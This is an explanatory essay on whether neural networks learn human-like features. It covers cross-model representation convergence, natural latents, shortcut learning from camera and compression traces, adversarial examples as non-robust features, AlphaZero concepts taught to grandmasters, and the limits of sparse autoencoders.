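Language models that predicted text better had higher similarity scores with vision models, and better vision models also scored higher with language models. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that the ones that could solve more tasks were more alike. But the highest score between language and vision was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

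"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes large models less likely to find elaborate ones of their own.

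The argument from many tasks is the most relevant to salience. Under the information bottleneck, the best features depend on what someone wants to predict, so a designer has less to decide when the model has to predict almost everything. But the model still has limited capacity, and somebody chose the tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein shapes, may not converge with others.

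They also prove convergence in an idealised world made up of separate events. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from those paired at random. At its best, the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant,

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose rain and umbrellas each occur in 10% of moments, and both occur in 4%. If they were unrelated, both would occur in only 1%, so K is log 4. Now suppose that each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. The pictures of rain and umbrellas then occur together just as often as the sentences do, so a learner that sees only pictures and a learner that reads only sentences both arrive at log 4.

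Real photographs and captions do not match one to one. Thousands of photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and no photograph quite conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They expect the information shared by two kinds of data to limit how closely models trained on them can agree.

Even perfect agreement of this kind would not determine the features, because rotating a representation leaves its dot products unchanged. A model that describes squares by brightness and size would agree perfectly with one that uses two rotated combinations of them, although only the first has a feature for brightness.

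### How far the models agree

Researchers have since disputed how much convergence there is. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that large models can score as more alike simply because they are large. Wider models represent each item with more numbers, which can inflate centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that compares all the similarities between items at once. CKA gives a positive score even to random numbers if there are many of them per test item. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to match well by accident.

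Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.2, a real score s becomes (s − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or zero if s is below 0.2. With this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

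The shuffling also answers part of a philosophical objection. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations, which become easier to find as the space of possible correlations grows. Chance matches would survive shuffling, and the agreement about neighbours goes well beyond what they would produce. But shuffling can't rule out correlations caused by how people collected the pictures and captions.

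Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also questioned the agreement about neighbours. They still looked for ten neighbours but searched among many more items. The agreement score between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million.

The number of items strongly affects how much two models appear to agree. Suppose both models group trains together but disagree completely about which trains are most alike. If a collection of 1,024 pictures contains eleven trains, the ten nearest neighbours of each train are the other ten in both models, so the models agree perfectly. The small collection therefore tests only whether the models group trains together. A collection of 15 million pictures with the same proportion of trains has about 160,000. The two models' lists of a train's ten nearest neighbours will then almost never overlap.

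Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the drop doesn't just mean that the test became too hard for any two models. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection, the agreement between vision and language models held steady. The two kinds of model share broad categories, but not the finer arrangement within them.

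Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write detailed captions for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, where it was still well below the agreement between two vision models. The researchers also tested 55 language models. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models no longer followed the upward trend, but the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

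*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes these criticisms, arguing that agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. The paper links all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects everything, and finds that the trees of better models have more links in common. This trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that every such tree must contain the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so comparing trees mostly repeats the neighbour test with one neighbour per item.

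Shi and colleagues also defend the possibility of global convergence. They show that the correction for the best pair of layers can itself create a downward trend, because the score expected by chance changes from model to model. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not reverse the trend. They consider the question open, and think the studies disagree largely because their tests differ in strength.

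These studies largely agree on the result that matters most for the problem of salience. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text both learn to separate trains from dogs, which supports the idea that learners find human categories unaided. It is much less clear that the two kinds of model would agree on the distinctions within a category, which are often the ones that interest a specialist.

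### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a different reason why the world might determine the features. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) starts from the observation that a short summary of a thing usually contains everything about it that matters far away. A gear consists of a vast number of moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. In a box of bouncing balls, tiny uncertainties grow until nobody can predict any ball's position, but the total energy and the number of balls stay the same.

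The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most physical systems have such short summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn them. If this is right, a feature is worth learning when it carries information about distant things, and nobody has to specify a purpose. Wentworth presents it as an empirical hypothesis that still needs testing.

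Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalized part of this problem as a theorem. In their setup, Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as photographs of two parts of a bicycle. They make identical predictions about the photographs, but each may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem addresses when Alice can be sure that her latent variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever his is.

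The theorem requires both latent variables to satisfy mediation, meaning that each must account for everything the two photographs have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once it is known. Alice's guarantee then holds exactly when Λ also satisfies redundancy, meaning that she could work out Λ from either photograph alone. The colour of the bicycle frame is redundant in this sense, since any small patch of the frame reveals it. A variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

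When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

1. By redundancy, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix the value of Bob's latent variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So once Bob's variable is known, Λ has only one possible value.
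4. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known. He could also use X₂. For Alice's guarantee to cover both cases, she must be able to compute Λ from each of them, which is redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so either one is enough to determine it. Once it is known, the motions of the molecules in one part give no further information about those in the other. Any model that explains how the two parts are related must therefore contain the temperature in some form. This result does not depend on how Bob's model works or what he wants it for.

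However, natural latents do not always exist. The exact conditions require a quantity that both observations determine perfectly, which is rare. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when mediation and redundancy hold approximately. They have no such guarantee for when Alice's and Bob's predictions agree only approximately, and real training achieves at most approximate agreement.

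The theorem also doesn't settle every choice about features, so people have to make some of them. Like K, it gives no reason to prefer brightness and size to the two rotated factors, because both pairs carry the same information.

More importantly, someone has to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. In a single frame of Doom, any patch of a brick wall reveals the pattern of the bricks, so the pattern is roughly a natural latent for patches of the wall. A monster that appears in only one patch is not redundant. If X₁ and X₂ are successive frames instead, the natural latent still includes the bricks, but it can also include the monster, because both frames show it. A natural latent includes everything that the observations share, and a learner that can't store all of it needs some way to select what to leave out.

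*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of what those abstractions are. Most of the evidence bears only on the first claim. For example, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must have largely worked out the categories beforehand. They also cite Huh and colleagues. Both pieces of evidence suggest that learners share categories, but neither shows that the categories are natural latents.

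### Shared data or a shared world

Learners might also agree because they have similar designs and learn from things people made. People take photographs of what interests them and write captions about what they notice. A vision model and a language model would then have the same categories because both learned them indirectly from people.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human abilities, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Their study of colour has a similar problem. They arranged colours by which ones tend to occur near each other in photographs, and the result resembled the arrangements in language models and human perception. But cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. A bee, which sees ultraviolet, might need a different arrangement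 for the same scene.

The test items also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that a representation is the product of a model and its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations agree. If the test pictures fall into obvious groups, two models can agree about them without having much else in common.

Video from a camera worn by a child can help separate some of these explanations, because no photographer framed it. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks without labels on 200 hours of such video, recorded over two years from one child's head. On a range of tests, the best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. They learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects.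 Networks trained on video from two other children gave similar results.

So broad categories don't depend on millions of carefully framed photographs. This counts against the narrowest version of the rival explanation, that photographers supply the categories. But the networks were also less focused on objects than those trained on ImageNet, as one would expect if framing contributes something. People also shape what a child sees. Parents choose the toys, manufacturers make chairs to recognisable designs, and the child turns towards whatever is interesting. The researchers still needed labelled images to find out what the networks had learned. A stronger test would use data from a place that people hadn't built or chosen to look at, recorded with sensors unlike human senses.

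Another test, the odd-one-out task, compares models directly with people. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Researchers determine a model's choice by finding the two pictures whose representations are closest and picking the third. Recognition tests don't measure which things a model represents as similar, because a model can distinguish cats, dogs and lorries without representing cats as more like dogs than like lorries.

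*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) found that a vision model's size and architecture made almost no difference to its agreement with human choices, while the training data and objective mattered much more. This counts against the idea that all learners converge on one representation, because larger and better models should then agree more with people. The models represented some human concepts well, such as food and animals, but not others, such as royalty and sport. This pattern fits the view that some groupings are natural and others exist because people care about them. For example, a crown and a throne look nothing alike, and only someone who knows about monarchy has a reason to group them.

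In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found that vision models did not accurately capture every level of the human concept hierarchy, in which a terrier is a dog, a dog is an animal and an animal is a living thing. The researchers trained one model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices and used it to adjust several others. The adjusted models agreed better with people on new similarity tasks, performed better on a range of ordinary tasks and were more reliable on unfamiliar images. Human similarity judgements therefore gave the models useful structure that they had not learned in their original training.

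## Predictive features that people do not notice

A network does not have to tell cats from dogs the way people do. A photograph of a cat shows ears and whiskers, but it also contains faint traces of the camera and the compression software. If the cat and dog pictures in the training data differ in any of these respects, the network can use the difference to lower its loss, whether or not a person would think to.

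A shortcut is a feature that predicts well in training but fails when conditions change. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that researchers have no single formal definition of a shortcut. Some call a feature a shortcut if it fails on data from a new source, others if it has no causal connection to the label, and others if tiny deliberate changes to the input can disrupt it.

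Their own definition of shortcut bias compares two features. Suppose the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and that in training the low digits are mostly red and the high ones mostly green. A classifier that relies on colour gives different answers for a red 3 and a green 3, but the same answer for a red 3 and a red 8. Under the definition, this classifier has a shortcut bias of 1, and one that relies only on the digit has a bias of 0. In an experiment with coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature only later.

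This definition requires a correct answer for every image. Unlabelled images don't come with one, so a feature learned from them is a shortcut only relative to a task that someone specifies.

People overlook predictive features for different reasons. They may see a feature but consider it irrelevant, like the colour of a digit. They may be unable to perceive it, like the traces of a file format. Or they may not yet understand a feature that could be useful to them, like the idea behind a strange but strong chess move. Training does not distinguish between these cases, because each feature lowers the loss.

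### A pattern anyone can see

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object, with one texture for each kind. They computed features with existing encoders, including DINOv2, and trained only a simple classifier on those features. They then tested the classifier on images with the texture of a different kind of object.

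When the texture had matched the object in only 10% of the training images, which is chance, the classifier recognised 56.9% of the objects in these conflicting images. When the texture had always matched, it recognised 11.4% and predicted the texture's class 85.5% of the time. These figures are averages over six encoders and the raw pixels. The encoders were the same in both conditions, so they still represented the objects. The classifier did not use that information because the texture predicted the training labels more reliably.

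The same classifier was 100% accurate on test images where texture and object agreed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Park and colleagues knew about the textures, so they could expose the problem with images in which texture and object disagreed, but people can't build this kind of test for a feature they don't know about.

### Traces of cameras and compression

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for features that people can't normally see. They trained linear probes on 47 frozen image encoders to recover how each picture was taken or processed. For many of the encoders trained to match images with captions, the probes identified the correct one of six JPEG compression levels more than 80% of the time.

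Testing for the camera was harder because the subject of a photograph can indicate which camera took it. Bird photographers, for instance, tend to use long lenses. The researchers therefore masked 95% of each image, which left too little to recognise the subject. Every caption-trained encoder still identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

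These traces can interfere with recognition. The team photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture of each pair to search for the other. Some encoders found the right picture almost every time when the rest of the collection came from a different type of camera than the query. When the rest came from the same type, the success rate of one of these encoders fell below 85%, because a picture of a different scene taken with a similar camera could match the query more closely than the correct picture did.

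In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that encoders learn these traces because they help to predict labels and captions. For example, among 40 million captioned web images with camera data, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

Researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and recompressed the images. They varied the share of images that received their class's setting instead of a random one, and trained a network on each version. When setting and class were uncorrelated, a probe could barely recover the JPEG setting from the network's features. As the correlation grew, the probe recovered the setting more accurately. It also became better at recovering the amount of resizing and the make of camera, which nobody had manipulated. The network seems to have learned to detect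 fine pixel traces in general.

Strong correlations also made the network worse at recognising objects in ordinary test images. Its accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same class-dependent way, so a test that shared the correlation would have hidden the damage, as with the textures. A similar experiment with captions used three sets of 6.4 million images. Stronger correlations between topic and camera settings interfered more with recognition, but their effect on how well a probe could recover the settings was less clear.

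The researchers measured interference from compression by classifying each test image according to its nearest neighbours. In one condition, only training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting. In the other, only images of the wrong classes shared it. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions shows how much compression affects which images the encoder treats as similar. For cameras, the researchers compared the two versions of the paired-photograph search.

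They tried two fixes. One was to blur images, distort their colours and convert some to greyscale during training. The other was to add a linear layer to a finished encoder. They alternately trained a classifier to recover the JPEG setting from this layer's output and trained the layer to defeat the classifier while keeping the features close to the originals. The results for a network trained on the original ImageNet labels were as follows, with every figure a percentage or a gap in percentage points:

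| Fix | JPEG setting recovered | Interference from JPEG | Interference from camera type | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2 |
| Augmentations | 30.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2 |
| Both | 24.7 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5 |

Both fixes reduced interference but slightly lowered accuracy. The added layer also reduced interference from camera type, although the researchers had trained it only against JPEG settings. But someone still had to suspect that compression mattered before they could train the layer.

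All of these training experiments used labels or captions, so they do not show that unlabelled training produces the same sensitivity. DINOv2, which learns without labels, was among the least sensitive encoders. Ramos and colleagues found that 70.0% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera in one version of CLIP, a caption-trained model, compared with 54.1% in DINOv2. Stojnić and colleagues link DINOv2's lower sensitivity partly to its use of blurring, colour distortion and greyscale as augmentations.

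Self-supervised models are still somewhat sensitive to features that people do not notice. Two crops of one photograph come from the same camera and the same file, so a trace of either can help a model match them. An earlier network, which Doersch and colleagues trained without labels to predict the relative positions of image patches, used the colour fringes that camera lenses produce.

The traces could also help an investigator looking for fakes, because networks trained with strong JPEG correlations were better at detecting AI-generated images.

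### Race and sex in chest X-rays

Networks trained to predict a specific attribute can use features of medical images that people do not notice. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists can't identify race from the images. Body-mass index, one possible explanation, scored only 0.55 on its own, and the networks could still predict race when the researchers removed much of the coarse or fine detail from the images.

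This shows that the images contain information about race. But the networks were trained on race labels, so it does not show that a network trained for another purpose would represent race, let alone use it. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined networks trained to detect disease. They warn that recovering race from such a network's features is not enough to show that its diagnoses depend on race.

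The evidence on which features a network encodes without being trained to predict them comes from self-supervised models. In *RAD-DINO*, Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder on chest X-rays using DINOv2's method, without reports or diagnoses. Its features predicted patients' sex and age better than the features of encoders trained with radiologists' reports, probably because the reports seldom mention either. This finding does not establish how strongly such an encoder represents race.

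Sex is visible in many chest X-rays, so a radiologist who ignores it may have judged it irrelevant to the diagnosis. The features that reveal race are harder to identify and may not be anatomical. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, found that technical factors such as the field of view affected a network's predictions of race. Part of the signal may therefore come from how the image was taken, like the traces a camera leaves in a photograph.

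### Learning from apparently wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Researchers had mostly treated these errors as aberrations. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the errors arise because networks use features that predict the label but that people can't perceive.

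They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that

E[y f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst small change δ to every image:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose ear shape and a fine pixel pattern both have an average y f(x) of 0.6. If small changes to the image can lower the average for ear shape by only 0.1, to 0.5, ear shape is robust. The pixel pattern is useful but non-robust if the same changes can lower its average by 1, to −0.4, because it then points to the wrong class.

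To test whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and pick another class at random, for example "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly, so that an ordinary trained classifier calls it a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although it still looks like a dog to people.
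4. Train a new classifier on these images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained classifier. It reached 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with broader classes, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

A stricter version of the experiment assigned each class a fixed wrong label, so every dog was labeled "cat", for example. A classifier that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats and fail the test. The new classifiers still reached 43.7% and 64.4% accuracy, so they must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for real cats.

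Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a "human phenomenon". People care about ears and tails, but training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor these features over an equally predictive pixel pattern. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an explanation of such a classifier that mentions only features people can see will leave out some of the features it uses.

Later work qualified the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the alterations also contain faint robust features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version. The stricter version is harder to explain this way, because the visible content of every image points to the wrong answer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in a particular classifier and reflect nothing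 in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist alongside those that exploit predictive features.

### Do other learners find the same features?

Ilyas and colleagues used labels both to create the alterations and to train the new classifiers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether self-supervised learners could use the same features. They made one set of images containing features used by an ordinary classifier and another containing features used by a classifier trained to resist attacks. They trained encoders on each set with contrastive learning, masked image modelling and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and divided each encoder's accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on natural images.

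On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning scored 0.791 with the robust features and 0.433 with the non-robust ones. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, it scored 0.775 and 0.074. Training with labels on the same non-robust images scored 0.645. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and that a real feature should be useful to many kinds of learner.

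This is good evidence that self-supervised learners do not simply find the same invisible features as supervised ones, but weaker evidence that the features are not real. Contrastive learning crops and recolours images, which can destroy fine pixel patterns, and none of the three methods rewards an encoder for keeping a pattern because it predicts a label, so a real but faint pattern could fail the test. The researchers also extracted non-robust features from the self-supervised encoders themselves. These did not transfer well to other methods either, so each method may have invisible features of its own.

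Gorton and Lewis (2025) offer another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has units if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. If an attacker raises each of 100 features by 0.1, and each overlaps with a target feature by 0.1, the target rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which may be enough to change the network's answer.

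Gorton and Lewis found that in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units, more superposition generally made adversarial attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and had to measure superposition indirectly. They argue that the alterations used in attacks look like noise because they combine many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. In their view, the overlaps come from how the network stores its features, even though the features may be useful. They say that researchers still don't agree on the mechanism.

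### Signal, noise and artefacts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that dividing features into real ones and noise is too simple, because some may be artefacts. An artefact can predict something without being a property of the thing under study. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about where the sun was, but the lens produced its row of glowing discs, which were not in the scene. Some non-robust features might likewise be products of how the network processes images.

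People's failure to see a feature doesn't make it an artefact, because a network might detect something real that human senses miss. Many birds, for example, have a type of colour receptor that people lack, so plumage that looks dull to a person may have a striking pattern to a potential mate.

Buckner connects this to Goodman's "grue" and to Quine's reply that people's sense of similarity comes from natural selection. Buckner takes this reply as a reason to trust that sense only as a starting point. If a network's inscrutable features led to better predictions and more control, a follower of Quine would have reason to adopt them.

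Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose. A lens flare is a defect in a survey photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with flares to suggest a bright future.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In chess, people have learned from a feature they had not understood. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from it that people did not already have.

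They compared the moves that AlphaZero preferred with alternatives that it had considered and rejected. If z⁺ stands for the network's activations along a preferred line of play and z⁻ for those along a rejected one, they looked for the vector v that minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small favours a direction that uses few units. The resulting v is a candidate concept, a direction along which the preferred line scores higher.

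Many such directions could be meaningless, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept, and kept the concept only if this version then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same type. They also discarded any concept that patterns from human games could represent just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

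Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated a few of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

The study was small, and each player solved so few puzzles that the smallest gain amounts to about one more correct answer. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from practice. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero preferred, so the scores measure agreement with the program, which is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero wins. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least some features that humans do not yet understand.

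AlphaZero had help with the problem of salience because the rules of chess define winning. The researchers also started from AlphaZero's choices between moves, which directed their search towards features that matter for winning. Someone searching for features in an encoder trained on unlabelled photographs has no such choices to guide them.

### Telling an artefact from a discovery

Buckner proposes investigating where a feature comes from. Some image-generating networks used to produce faint checkerboard patterns. Researchers traced these to the way one operation moved across the image, and could then reduce them by changing the operation. If changing an arbitrary design choice makes a feature disappear while the data stay the same, the feature is probably an artefact.

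He also suggests checking whether different methods find the same feature, as sociologists do when they combine several imperfect surveys. Li and colleagues' experiment is one such test. But methods can share a flaw, and until researchers know what produces a feature, they can't be sure they have varied the right thing. For example, AlphaZero's student provides only modest support because it was an earlier version of the same program, while the grandmasters provide more independent evidence.

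The most informative test of a predictive feature is to intervene. Buckner used to cycle through a German forest where flickering sunlight reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. During his time in Germany, the aura predicted the forest perfectly, but medicine that prevented the aura would not have changed the trees. By contrast, a grandmaster can use a concept to choose a move, play it, and see whether the position improves.

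A feature can be a real property of an image without being relevant to what the image shows. Camera traces have a known physical origin, and many different encoders detect them, but they carry information about the file. Recompressing a photograph of a dog can change the traces without changing the dog, so using them to identify the animal is a shortcut.

Proteins are a harder case, because people can't easily judge the features themselves. Networks may predict how a protein folds from patterns that span its whole length and that no chemist can interpret. Buckner argues that if chemists could use such a pattern to produce a chosen fold, this would be strong evidence that the pattern is not just an artefact. He allows that scientists in some fields can't intervene in this way, and may have to settle for showing that a pattern holds across many different situations.

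## Finding a network's features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can confirm that a network represents something, but only if a person has already thought to look for it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known attempt to list a network's features without choosing them in advance. An SAE takes the activations of another network, usually a language model, and learns to rebuild them from a few active features in a large dictionary.

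### Why single units are hard to read

Radford and colleagues read sentiment off a single unit, which is simpler than training a sparse autoencoder. But most units in a language model are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which feature directions overlap. Gorton and Lewis also attribute adversarial examples to this overlap.

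Suppose a layer has two units but represents three features: legal text as (1, 0), Arabic as (−0.5, 0.87) and DNA sequences as (−0.5, −0.87). The three directions are 120 degrees apart. The first unit has the value −0.5 for both Arabic and DNA, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them. A later layer can distinguish them by taking the dot product of the activations with each feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. For an Arabic text, this gives 1 for Arabic and 0 for the other two.

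The scheme gets worse as more features become active. A legal text in Arabic produces (0.5, 0.87), from which the later layer recovers both features at half strength. If all three features are active, they cancel out and the layer recovers none of them. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at a time. This is plausible for language, since any one sentence involves very few of the concepts a model can represent.

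### From activations to a named feature

If superposition is right, each list of activations x is a sum of a few feature directions, and an SAE tries to recover them. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z says how active one dictionary feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

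L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing x. An ordinary autoencoder is limited by its short code, but here z is much longer than x. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. The limit therefore has to come from the second term, which adds up the entries of z and so favours explanations that use few features. The constant λ sets how much reconstruction error the designer will accept for a sparser explanation.

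Designers also fix the length of each column of W_dec at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every entry of z and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making z any sparser. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

Getting from here to a feature with a name takes several more steps:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
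2. Train the SAE on those activations.
3. For each dictionary feature, collect the texts that activate it most.
4. Ask a person or a language model what those texts have in common, for example "citations in scientific papers".
5. Have a language model use the description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and score its predictions.
6. Change the feature's value inside the original model and see how the output changes. The AI company Anthropic used this method to build a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

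Steps 1 and 2 are unsupervised feature learning on activations instead of photographs, so the question of what counts as a feature arises again, this time for the SAE. The SAE's designers choose the text, the layer, the dictionary size and λ, and the loss ranks features by how much they help to reconstruct the activations.

Korznikov and colleagues showed how strongly this ranking favours common features. They made artificial activations, each with 100 numbers, from 3,200 known directions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Each SAE had a dictionary of exactly the right size. All four designs tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of which were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost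 none. The directions were random, and a real network's features may be arranged in a way that makes them easier to recover. Still, a rare feature contributes little to the total error, even if it matters a lot to someone checking the model for rare but dangerous behaviour.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily solve this, because some features may be curved instead of straight. The days of the week, for example, seem to form a loop in GPT-2, an early language model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found that an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a circle with dozens of dictionary entries, each active on a short arc. In one simulation, a single common curved feature took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million captured only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens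 in real models. In their tests on artificial shapes, this effect stopped early when the data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle.

### Two features that always occur together

Suppose a language model represents "in French" as (1, 0) and "about tax" as (0, 1). A researcher trains an SAE on the files of a French tax office, where every document is in French and about tax, so every activation is (1, 1).

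One dictionary has a feature for each, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are active at strength 1, so the penalty is λ × 2. Another has a single feature pointing halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), which is active at strength 1.41. It rebuilds (1, 1) just as well, and its penalty is only λ × 1.41. The loss is therefore lower with one "French tax" feature than with the two features that the model has. Removing the penalty doesn't help, because then any pair of directions that add up to (1, 1) fits perfectly, including (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8). More files from the same office wouldn't help either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) concludes more generally that, without further assumptions, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together.

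The mistake shows up when a text has one feature without the other. An English tax form produces (0, 1), but the closest reconstruction using the combined feature is (0.5, 0.5), which wrongly represents the form as partly French. The researcher could fix this by adding English tax forms or French novels to the training text, but would first have to suspect that the two features were separate.

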